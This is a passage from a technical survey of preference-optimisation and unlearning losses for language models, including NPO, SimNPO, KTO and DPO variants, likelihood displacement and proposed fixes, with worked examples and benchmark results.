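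Forget quality measures how closely the unlearned model resembles the retrained one. For each question about a forgotten author, the evaluator adjusts each answer's probability for length, then divides the average probability of five wrong answers by the probability of a paraphrased correct answer. A statistical test compares the distributions of these ratios in the two models. Forget quality is the test's p-value, and a value above 0.05 counts as meaningful forgetting. Utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores, three each for the authors to keep, real authors and general facts, so a single score near zero brings utility close to zero.

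Some of the older methods passed the 0.05 threshold in the 1% task, but only versions of NPO passed it in the 5% task. In the 10% task, only NPO with an added retain loss (the ordinary SFT loss on the authors to keep) passed it while preserving most of the model's utility. The comparison used each method's best epoch, which favored gradient ascent.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, repeated the two harder tasks with the same model:

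| Method | Forget quality, 5% | Utility, 5% | Forget quality, 10% | Utility, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

NPO lowered the overall utility score only slightly, but in the 5% task, the score for how much of the correct answer the model reproduces fell from 0.98 to 0.47 on the authors it was supposed to remember. The overall drop was small because two thirds of the utility score comes from questions about real authors and general facts, where scores fell much less.

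In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) found worse damage. Using NPO on the 5% task reduced utility from 0.76 to 0.11. Fan and colleagues had tuned β and the weight of the retain loss, which may explain part of the difference. Zhou and colleagues suspected that utility fell because NPO lowered the probability of every word in an unwanted answer, including "the" and "was born in". But when they applied NPO only to the words ChatGPT-4 had marked as unwanted, utility still fell by 74%. The remaining words in those answers became less likely even though the loss no longer targeted them. Adding an SFT loss on those words slowed the decline considerably.

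Adding a retain loss can improve forgetting as well as utility. When Zhang and colleagues raised its weight from 0 to 2 in the 10% task, forget quality and utility both improved, and forget quality dropped only when they raised the weight further, to 5. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts in it. This makes sense because the retrained model, which is the target, also answers questions about unfamiliar authors in fluent sentences with invented details.

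When the task was to forget 20% or 30% of the authors, NPO with the retain loss was the only method to pass the forget-quality threshold. At 50%, it reached only about 0.001 with the standard weights, but raising the retain weight to 5 let it pass with utility above 0.55. A weight of 12 did the same at 90%. These are the first meaningful results for such large deletions, but they are less impressive than they sound. Forget quality was still measured on questions about the original 10% of authors, and weighting the retain loss 12 times as heavily as the NPO loss makes the procedure look more like fine-tuning on a small dataset than unlearning.

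The researchers also tried ordinary DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer. Those models started to give that answer to common-knowledge questions as well.

### Good and bad answers without pairs

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also does without pairs, but it can use good answers when there are some. A company can collect the labels it needs with a thumbs-up button. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took the idea from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. The loss is

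good answer: λ_D · [ 1 − σ( β(log-ratio − z₀) ) ]

bad answer: λ_U · [ 1 − σ( β(z₀ − log-ratio) ) ]

where λ_D and λ_U set how much each kind of example counts. The baseline z₀ is the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference model. NPO has a fixed baseline of zero in the same place.

Suppose training raises a good answer's log-ratio by 2, but only by making the model wordier in general, so that the baseline also rises by 2. The difference between them is still zero, so the loss on that answer hasn't improved. To reduce the loss, training has to raise the log-ratios of good answers by more than it raises those of the model's typical output.

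Computing the divergence properly would require fresh samples at every step. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. They don't use the real pairs because those answers were included in the dataset for being unusually good or bad. They acknowledge that the estimate is biased, and no gradient passes through it.

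KTO also differs from NPO in how it treats bad answers that have become more likely. Its gradient weight is largest when the log-ratio equals the baseline and shrinks in both directions. At β = 1 and z₀ = 0, a bad answer that has become 100 times more or less likely has 4% of its initial weight. In NPO, the weight of an answer that has become 100 times more likely would nearly double. This makes KTO less sensitive to wrong labels, but Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that it may also neglect correctly labelled answers that are hard to learn.

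"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" compares KTO with DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, splitting each preference pair into one good and one bad example for KTO. After SFT, the two methods did about equally well. Without SFT, KTO did significantly better on the 7- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models. In another test, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.5 on school mathematics problems after KTO and 40.0 after DPO. Removing z₀ cut KTO's score to 49.5.

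KTO also worked with few good answers. On Llama-7B, it still beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples and raised λ_D to 13.3 to compensate. This is fairly strong evidence that KTO doesn't need pairs, but it doesn't show whether KTO needs good answers. When Zhang and colleagues adapted KTO to TOFU, where every labelled answer was bad, it missed the threshold in the 5% and 10% tasks.

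### Whether the reference misdirects the effort

NPO's weight, W, depends on how far an answer's probability has fallen from its starting value. Fan and colleagues object that these starting values differ. Suppose the tokens of one unwanted answer have an average probability of 0.99 and those of another 0.1. The model has memorised the first answer and barely knows the second, but both start with W = 1 and still have equal weights after their probabilities fall by the same factor. Training therefore suppresses an answer the model would hardly have given, and may leave the memorised one too likely.

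Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the reference model and divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, |y|:

L_SimNPO = −(2/β) · log σ( −(β/|y|) · log π_θ(y|x) − γ )

They usually set the margin γ to zero. If p̄ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, the gradient weight becomes

(1/|y|) · 2p̄^β / (1 + p̄^β)

At β = 2.5, the second factor is 0.99 for the memorised answer and 0.006 for the barely known one, so SimNPO concentrates on the memorised answer from the start.

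The evidence for the objection comes mostly from TOFU's 5% task. NPO's forget quality was 0.58 on the shorter half of the answers and 0.81 on the longer half. In a second test, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on only half of the forget set and then unlearned both halves. NPO scored 0.00 on the half the model had memorised and 0.47 on the half it had never seen. SimNPO scored 0.70 on both and preserved more utility than NPO (0.57 against 0.49).

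Fan and colleagues explain the second result by saying that a memorised answer has a higher π_ref and so a smaller W. That would be right if π_θ were the same for both answers, but at the start π_θ equals π_ref, so W is 1 for both. A likelier explanation is that when the probabilities of two answers fall by the same factor, the answer that began near certainty remains more probable. The measure is also a little suspect here, because before any unlearning the model failed the test of forgetting even on the half it had never seen, scoring only 0.01.

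SimNPO both removes the reference and corrects for length, and some of its advantage comes from the length correction. Even gradient ascent with a retain loss forgot much better once Fan and colleagues divided each answer's gradient by its length. Their cleanest test of the reference alone used a tiny model trained on artificial sequences of equal length. Its training data included only one of the two groups of unwanted sequences, and NPO unlearned the two groups more unevenly than SimNPO did.

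On the full benchmarks, SimNPO raised forget quality to 0.99 in TOFU's 5% task and 0.45 in the 10% task. In a test of forgetting the Harry Potter books, the model's score on knowledge it was meant to keep fell from 67.0 to 48.3 with SimNPO and to 23.7 with NPO. When the target was a whole area of knowledge, both methods cut accuracy on questions about hazardous biology from 65% to 26%, about what guessing would achieve. Accuracy on a general knowledge test also fell, from 59% to 48% with SimNPO and to 44% with NPO.

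*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) disputes the favourable picture. It reports that SimNPO often drifted far from the original model and that its utility was starkly degraded even with a retain loss, and it attributes this to the lack of any term that limits the drift. Restoring NPO's reference would only partly fix the problem, because that term covers only the unwanted answers. Both methods rely mainly on the retain loss to protect the rest of the model. Descriptions of SimNPO differ on whether it includes one. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) presents it as having no explicit retain objective, whereas Fan and colleagues used one in their experiments, so results reported for SimNPO may come from quite different training.

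### Penalising the reference model's own answer

These losses can also supplement ordinary preference training. DPO trains on two stored answers to each prompt, often written by other models, but not on the reference model's own answer. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) adds that answer and trains the model to make it less probable. Before training, the reference model generates one answer to each prompt by always choosing the most probable next token. The loss is DPO's plus a penalty on this answer, which applies only while the trained model gives the preferred answer a lower probability than the dispreferred one (Δ_θ < 0). In the best version, the penalty has SimNPO's form and grows in proportion to |Δ_θ|.

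In the Canberra example, the reference model's most likely answer, "Sydney", is also the dispreferred answer, so the penalty reinforces DPO's existing push against it. The method does something DPO doesn't when the reference model's most likely answer isn't in the pair.

Sun reports length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.8% | 66.9% |
| SimPO | 44.0% | 73.1% |
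| DPO with the penalty | 46.4% | 78.2% |

On Llama, a penalty in NPO's form scored 43.9%. Token-by-token unlikelihood training scored 41.4%, slightly below plain DPO. These are good results from a small change, but they come from one benchmark, and Sun ranked the penalty settings by their scores on that benchmark. The fifth-best setting on Llama scored 43.5%, below SimPO.

Whether the penalty applies also depends on length, since the margin can be negative just because the preferred answer is longer. The penalised models wrote longer answers than the DPO models, though nobody has shown that this dependence is the cause. The penalty lowers the probability of both bad answers that the reference model tends to give and good answers that happen not to be in the pair, and Sun leaves open how to tell the two apart.

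### What takes the answer's place

Suppose NPO has cut the probability of "Sydney" from 0.7 to 0.007. The other 0.993 could be 0.893 for Canberra and 0.1 for Melbourne, or the other way round. The loss is the same either way, because it contains only Sydney's log-ratio. Paired training at least includes an answer whose probability is meant to rise.

Zhou and colleagues point out that a token's probability can fall while its own raw score stays the same, if the scores of other tokens rise. NPO doesn't distinguish this from a drop in the token's own score, so it can distort the model's preferences among words unrelated to the forgotten fact. They propose comparing raw scores instead of probabilities.

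Samples printed by Fan and colleagues show what a model can output in place of the undesired answers. One question was about the parents of an invented author, who were a real estate agent and a doctor. The NPO model's answer gave their professions as research scientist and counsellor, followed by a stray German word. When prompted for examples of another author's style, both the NPO and SimNPO models repeated the word "running". The first answer counts as a success apart from the German, since the retrained model also made up two professions. With real people, a confident falsehood could be worse than a refusal, and nothing in the loss favours refusing.

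A low probability also doesn't mean that the knowledge is gone. The loss lowers the probability of particular wordings, but the model can still state the same fact in other words. In a test of forgetting BBC news articles, NPO cut the score for reproducing the text from 58.3 to 2.5, far below the 20.8 of a model retrained without the articles. The score for answering questions about their content fell only from 62.9 to 56.9, while the retrained model scored 33.3. SimNPO lowered this score further, to 44.8, still well above the retrained model's. Suppressing the text far below the retrained model's level can also reveal that the articles were deleted. Another score measures how easily an outsider can detect that a model was once trained on the articles, with zero matching the retrained model. NPO moved it from −98.7 to 108.9.

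Fan and colleagues cite other evaluations from 2024 in which adversarial prompts, or brief fine-tuning on a few of the forgotten examples, recovered supposedly unlearned information. This fits the earlier finding that DPO left GPT-2's toxic vectors in place and only made them harder to trigger. Fan and colleagues also retrained unlearned TOFU models on a fifth of the forget set for up to three epochs. Forget quality fell more slowly for SimNPO than for NPO. NPO was especially vulnerable when retrained on the shortest answers, which it had unlearned least well.

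## When the preferred answer loses probability too

The DPO loss on a pair falls whenever the preferred answer gains ground on the dispreferred one, and this can happen while both lose probability. Suppose that training on the Canberra pair, at β = 0.5, ends like this:

| Answer | Reference model | Trained model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Canberra (preferred) | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.693 |
| B, Sydney (dispreferred) | 0.70 | 0.10 | −1.946 |
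| C, Melbourne (in no pair) | 0.10 | 0.80 | +2.079 |

The relative margin is 1.253, so the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.428. But the right answer has become half as likely, and the model now outputs "Melbourne", which nobody rated, 80% of the time. A model that gave the right answer, the rejected answer and "Melbourne" probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 would have the same loss. One with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 would have a higher loss, 0.525, even though it would be three times as likely as the trained model to give the right answer.

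The KL-penalised objective behind DPO does distinguish between these models, because its penalty covers every answer the model gives. The model in the table has an average reward of 0.1 and a divergence of 1.40 nats, so it scores 0.1 − 0.5 × 1.40 = −0.60, compared with 0.20 for the untrained model.

The average log-probability of the preferred answers can fall during training even as the preference loss falls. Several groups had reported this problem before Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The accuracy figure in training logs doesn't reveal it, because that figure measures only relative gains. As *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out, both answers can lose probability while their ratio improves.

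The loss allows displacement but doesn't explain why it happens. If each of the three answers had a raw score that could change independently, DPO would raise Canberra's score, lower Sydney's by the same amount and leave Melbourne's unchanged. When the loss reached 0.428, Canberra and Sydney would each have a probability of 0.44 and Melbourne 0.12, and Canberra's probability would have risen at every step. In a real network, however, the same weights produce all the scores, so changing them to adjust one answer's score also affects the others.

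### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Earlier papers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, interference between many training examples or tokens, or the SFT phase before DPO. Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications. Each of their prompts contained a statement for the model to accept or reject with a single token. After one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt at a time.

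| Model | Preferred token over dispreferred | Preferred token's probability, before and at its lowest | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96, 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85, 0.01 | "No" after a space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99, 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65, 0.44 | Other forms of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
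| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99, 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98, 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Each figure is an average over ten prompts. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The drop from 0.99 to 0.03 in Llama is mostly benign, because the tokenizer has separate tokens for "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" after a space. The smaller drop from 0.98 to 0.39 is worse, because some of the probability went to "No" and "Never". In these tests, the catastrophic cases came from pairs of tokens with similar meanings.

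Displacement also occurred in base models without SFT, and with IPO, a related loss with a fixed target margin instead of an ever larger one. Displacement therefore requires neither SFT nor a large dataset. However, the one-prompt runs are artificial, and the table gives the lowest probability reached during training, which may not be the final one.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

In a more realistic experiment, Razin and colleagues started with two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark, they sampled two answers from the model and had a judge model label each as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, they used it as the preferred answer. Otherwise, a reward model chose between the two.

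DPO on these pairs cut Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. The training was meant only to increase refusals, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain the result.

In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so DPO trained the models to make one refusal more likely relative to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never". The preferred refusals lost probability, and the models began to comply with prompts they had originally refused twice. Choosing the preferred answer at random when both answers were of the same kind gave similar results, so the problem didn't come from how the reward model ranked refusals.

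When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two compliant answers, refusal rates also dropped, as they had on the full dataset. Displacement can't be the whole explanation here, because the training raised the probability of one compliant answer relative to another and the data contained no refusals. But the result means that a safety dataset can fail even when every label is defensible, if too many of its pairs compare answers of the same kind.

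### Why similar answers fall together

Razin and colleagues start their explanation with the last step of a language model's computation. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding h. Each token v in the vocabulary has a vector of the same dimension, its unembedding W_v. The token's raw score is the inner product of W_v and h.

Training widens the gap between "No" and "Never" by moving h in the direction W_No − W_Never. This also changes every other token's raw score, in proportion to the inner product of that token's vector with this direction.

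Suppose the vectors of "No", "Never" and "Yes" differ in only one coordinate, which measures how negative the word is: 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". Moving one unit in the direction from "Never" to "No", which is towards less negative, lowers the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, and raises the score of "Yes" by 1. If the probabilities start at 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, then after two units they are 0.13, 0.001 and 0.86. "No" is now about 126 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, but "Yes" has become the most likely answer.

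Training also adjusts the unembeddings, which favours the preferred token, so displacement occurs only if the change in the hidden state h outweighs that effect. Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token's log-probability falls faster, or rises more slowly, when the two answers' unembeddings have a larger inner product. The same happens when the unembeddings of other likely tokens point along the difference between the two answers' unembeddings.

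For answers of several tokens, the hidden embeddings at each position matter as well. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the preferred answer's tokens, and H_l the same sum for the dispreferred answer. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score of the pair is

CHES = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w

A high score predicts displacement, but the score is an approximation. In the exact result, each product of two embeddings has a coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues set all the coefficients to 1 after finding that most were positive. Their theory also treats every hidden embedding as a free parameter, whereas in a real network the embeddings depend on shared weights.

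They tested the score on two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. For each model, they ranked the pairs by CHES, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking and ran DPO on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. Preferred answers lost the most probability in the highest-scoring group and gained probability in the lowest. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other and the similarity of their final hidden embeddings, did not predict displacement in this way. So "similar" here refers to how the model processes the answers, which isn't the same as sharing many words.

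Length has a large effect on the score because hidden embeddings tend to point in roughly the same direction. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between the two answers' embeddings were positive. If every position contributed the same vector of length 1, a 20-token preferred answer paired with a 200-token dispreferred one would score 20 × 200 − 20² = 3,600. With the lengths reversed, the score would be −36,000. In high-scoring pairs, the preferred answer is therefore often the shorter one. Park and colleagues' length penalty gives those pairs more weight, so it might make displacement worse, though nobody seems to have tested this.

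### Pushing down an answer that is already unlikely

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) offers a different explanation, called the squeezing effect. It describes how lowering the probability of one answer during training affects the probabilities of all the others.

Take the reference probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 again, but suppose the answer to suppress is "Melbourne". Consider only the part of the gradient that lowers its log-probability. A step of size η lowers Melbourne's raw score by (1 − 0.1)η and raises every other answer's score by η times that answer's probability. Sydney's score therefore rises by 0.7η and Canberra's by only 0.2η. The effect depends heavily on which answer training pushes down:

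| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| After pushing down Melbourne, η = 2 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| After pushing down Sydney, η = 2 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.15 |

When the unwanted answer is the most likely one, the other answers gain the probability it loses. If it is already unlikely, it has little probability to lose, and nearly every answer loses probability to the most likely one. In the second row, Canberra has lost more than half its probability to Sydney, although the update involved neither answer.

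DPO also pushes the preferred answer up. In an example with three one-token answers, this upward push exactly cancels the side effect of pushing the rejected answer down, because both pushes act on the same three probabilities. In longer answers, the tokens after the point where the two answers first differ follow different text, so the pushes there act on different sets of probabilities and cancel only partly.

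DPO does little to prevent this problem, since a dispreferred answer that was already very unlikely still gets the full initial weight of 0.5. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) studies models that process images as well as text and finds that squeezing occurs when the dispreferred answer is an "easy negative". The loss on such a pair is already small, but the gradient from the dispreferred answer remains large and noisy.

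Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts from each of two preference datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probabilities of 14 kinds of answer, including paraphrases, replies to other prompts and scrambled sentences. Under DPO, even unrelated answers lost probability much faster than under SFT. The probability went to the answer that the model produces by always choosing its most likely next token. This effect grew as DPO continued and eventually made even the preferred answers less likely.

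### Where the two accounts meet

*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives a condition that connects the two accounts. Write s_w for the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability with respect to the model's weights, and s_l for the dispreferred answer's. A loss pushes the first answer up with some strength d_w and the second down with strength d_l, so a small training step moves the weights along d_w·s_w − d_l·s_l. The preferred answer's log-probability then changes at the rate

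d_w‖s_w‖² − d_l (s_w · s_l)

The first term is the push it receives directly, and the second is the drag from pushing down the other answer. In DPO the two strengths are always equal. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is typically positive, the preferred answer loses probability when

ρ‖s_l‖ > ‖s_w‖

This can't happen when the two gradients have equal length, because a cosine never exceeds 1. If the dispreferred answer's gradient is twice as long as the preferred answer's and ρ is 0.6, the left side is 1.2 times the right, and the preferred answer loses probability.

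Razin and colleagues' explanation is mainly about ρ, since answers that the model represents similarly have similar gradients. The CHES score has the same form, with summed hidden embeddings in place of the full gradients. Ren and Sutherland's explanation is mainly about ‖s_l‖, because the gradient of a token's log-probability is larger when the token is unlikely. In both explanations, the preferred answer loses probability because lowering the dispreferred answer's probability changes weights that both answers share.

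The accounts differ on where the probability goes. Ren and Sutherland expect the model's most likely answer to gain. But in the test with OLMo-1B, SFT had made "No" the most likely token, with a probability of 0.85. Squeezing should have raised its probability, but it fell to 0.01. The geometry of the embeddings can explain the single-token results. Squeezing can't explain any of them, because the two parts of the gradient act on the same probabilities when each answer is a single token. On the other hand, Razin and colleagues find it hard to say in general which long answers will gain, and Ren and Sutherland's prediction does fit their measurements on real datasets.

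Later papers disagree on whether these are one phenomenon. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" interchangeably. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) separates the decline in both answers' probabilities from the concentration of probability on confident outputs, and adds a third pattern, in which text that was already unlikely loses a disproportionate amount of probability. The separation seems more useful, since both answers in the opening table's Canberra example lose probability to the answer that was originally least likely.

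### When a decline does no harm

A preferred answer is one particular string of tokens, and good answers to most prompts can be worded in many ways. If a 200-token answer becomes a thousand times less likely because its probability has moved to an equally good paraphrase, users lose nothing. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved instruction following and benchmark scores, which suggests that the drop in probability is often harmless in ordinary chat training.

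Some decline is also what one should expect after SFT on the same preferred answers, an explanation that Razin and colleagues attribute to Rafailov and colleagues' work of 2024. The reason is a matter of arithmetic. If we draw answers from the reference model and average their log-ratios, the result is

E[log-ratio] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), with y sampled from π_ref

The average log-ratio over the reference model's answers is never positive, so once training changes the model's probabilities, the average log-probability of those answers must fall. SFT trains the reference to imitate the preferred answers. To the extent that it succeeds, the preferred answers are typical of the reference, so their average log-probability must fall too. This holds even for the ideal model. In the Canberra example, the optimum at β = 0.5 raises the probability of the right answer from 0.20 to 0.65, but the average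 log-ratio is −0.42.

But by the same formula, a large fall means the model has changed substantially. If the preferred answers are typical of the reference, an average fall of 50 nats means a divergence of 50 nats between the two models. The argument also doesn't explain which answers gain probability, and it doesn't apply to the base models that Razin and colleagues tested without SFT.

In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) writes that declines in the preferred answer's probability may not directly impair a model's final performance but make its outputs less stable and predictable. Log-probabilities can't be used alone to tell whether a particular decline matters. It is much more informative to measure the behaviour that the pairs were meant to teach, as Razin and colleagues did with refusal rates.

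### Changing the loss

The most direct remedy adds the SFT loss on the preferred answer to the DPO loss:

L = L_DPO − α log π_θ(y_w|x)

The SFT term, weighted by α, lowers the loss when the preferred answer becomes more likely in absolute terms. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) shows that the result is sensitive to α. The gradient of the loss with respect to the preferred answer's log-probability has magnitude β·σ(−β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)) + α, where the first part comes from DPO and the second from SFT. With the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the DPO part starts at 0.05, so the SFT part is 20 times as large. As the margin grows, the DPO part shrinks towards zero while α stays fixed, and training turns into SFT on the preferred answers.

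DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty only if the preferred answer has become less likely than under the reference. In the notation of implicit rewards, r_w and r_l, the loss is

L = −log σ( r_w − r_l − λ·max(0, −r_w) )

The penalty applies only when the preferred answer falls below its starting probability, and otherwise the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO. The preferred answer can still lose probability despite the penalty, because the loss can always fall further if the dispreferred answer becomes unlikely enough.

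DPO-Shift, from Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiplies the dispreferred answer's implicit reward by a factor f between 0 and 1:

L = −log σ( r_w − f·r_l )

This lowers the dispreferred answer's probability less strongly, which also reduces the downward pressure on the preferred answer, but the margin between them is smaller. Yang and colleagues prove that, after one training step, the preferred answer's log-probability and a smoothed measure of preference accuracy each differ from their values under DPO by an amount proportional to 1 − f. For an SFT version of Llama 3-8B on UltraFeedback's test pairs, the log-probability was higher than under DPO on 71% of pairs, and the accuracy measure was lower on 82%. They therefore recommend keeping f close to 1.

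They motivate the method with pairs from UltraFeedback whose answers hardly differ. In one, the preferred answer says that "Dan, the protagonist" got a coke out of the cooler, and the dispreferred answer leaves out "the protagonist". Near-duplicates like these cause trouble. In another pair, both printed answers are "Female." If the two are identical, the pair has no effect under DPO, because the two halves of its gradient cancel.

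Cho and colleagues' own method, Bounded-DPO, limits how much the loss can gain from the dispreferred answer. It replaces π_θ(y_l|x) in the loss with a mixture:

π_mix(y_l|x) = λπ_θ(y_l|x) + (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l|x)

The mixture never falls below (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l|x), however unlikely the dispreferred answer becomes. At λ = 0.5, driving Sydney's probability from 0.7 to zero only halves the value that enters the loss. After that, the loss can fall further only if Canberra's probability rises. Cho and colleagues also prove that if the loss on a pair falls at every step, the preferred answer keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its original probability. But training lowers the average loss over many pairs and may raise the loss on some of them, so individual answers have no such guarantee.

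The opening example makes it possible to compare these losses directly. All of them should rise when the probabilities move from 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, but some fall:

| Loss at β = 0.5 | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.428 | Falls |
| DPO plus likelihood term, α = 0.1 | 0.854 | 0.658 | Falls |
| DPO plus likelihood term, α = 1 | 2.303 | 2.731 | Rises |
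| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 0.693 | 1.392 | Rises |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.463 | Falls |
| Bounded-DPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.727 | Rises |

DPO-Positive's loss can also fall below its starting value, as it would if Canberra stayed at 0.1 and Sydney dropped below 0.011. A loss that falls in this table, such as DPO-Shift's, may still work in practice because it makes training less likely to reach a state where both answers have lost probability.

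Cho and colleagues see the dispreferred answer's dominance as a flaw in the shape of the DPO loss, because the gradient with respect to π_θ(y_l|x) contains the factor 1/π_θ(y_l|x), which grows without limit as that probability shrinks. But training changes weights rather than probabilities, and the gradients with respect to the two answers' log-probabilities are equal in size, so this argument overstates the asymmetry. A simpler version of it holds for short answers. Canberra can gain at most log 5 = 1.61 nats before its probability reaches 1, so a relative margin of 10 must come mostly from lowering Sydney's probability. A long preferred answer usually has far more room to rise.

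To test the losses in a real model, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. Under DPO, both the preferred and dispreferred answers lost probability, so answers outside the data gained it. The other three losses raised the preferred answer's probability and lowered the dispreferred one's. The likelihood term pushed the probability of preferred answers towards 1 and moved the model far from its reference, while DPO-Positive and Bounded-DPO kept it close. Training for 100 epochs on so little data would exaggerate any tendency to memorise, so the likelihood term probably causes less drift in normal use.

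They also compared benchmark scores after ordinary training runs:

| Method | Instruction following, 0.5B model | Instruction following, 7B model | School mathematics, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO plus likelihood term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO came first each time, but by small margins. The instruction-following test has only 541 prompts, each figure comes from one run, and Cho and colleagues implemented DPO-Positive themselves. The ranking of the other methods changes from column to column. The scores suggest that fixing displacement brings a modest gain on general benchmarks, which fits the view that displacement is often harmless there.

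### Changing the data or the balance of the updates

Razin and colleagues kept the loss unchanged and removed the pairs most likely to cause displacement. They ranked the refusal data by a version of the CHES score that corrects for length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. DPO on this small set raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Training on the full dataset with a likelihood term added to the loss also prevented the drop, but refusal rates rose less.

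Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusals began to fall again when more were kept. The filter mostly discarded pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers. In this dataset, keeping only pairs with one of each would probably give much of the benefit without the need to compute embeddings. The score should be more useful where answers don't fall into obvious categories, but the evidence that filtering improves behaviour comes only from refusals. DPO on a separate set of more varied answers, labelled by people, caused no displacement either, which supports the advice to collect pairs whose answers clearly differ.

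Ren and Sutherland add the dispreferred answers to the SFT data, so that these answers are no longer unlikely when DPO starts lowering their probability. According to their explanation, this removes the condition that causes squeezing.

Other proposals change how training uses the gradient. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* attributes squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply, and uses an existing optimisation method to avoid them. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) tests small changes to the weights and treats a change as favourable if it makes the preferred answer more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, so widening the gap between their probabilities is not enough.

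Chen and colleagues' method, reward calibration, adjusts the balance between the two pushes during training. Their condition implies that a step lowers the dispreferred answer's probability without lowering the preferred one's if d_w/d_l lies between ρn and n/ρ, where n is ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖. With n = 2 and ρ = 0.6, the range runs from 1.2 to 3.3, and DPO's fixed ratio of 1 falls below it. Reward calibration estimates n from the last layer's gradients and rescales the two pushes so that their ratio equals n, in the middle of the range. If the two gradients point in nearly the same direction, the range becomes very narrow, so the method can't help much with the most similar pairs.

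Calibration raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4 on Mistral-7B, but only from 44.8 to 45.3 on Qwen2.5-7B. The Mistral gain is probably so large because the uncalibrated run had failed. That model scored 22.7% on ARC, a science test where guessing gives about 25%, and a run with a very different loss got the same scores on three of the four multiple-choice tests. Oddly, the uncalibrated model still solved 37.6% of school mathematics problems, about as many as the calibrated one. Calibration changed the average by only 0.01 points for SimPO on Mistral, where the uncalibrated run was already working well.

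## When the reference model ranks the answers wrongly

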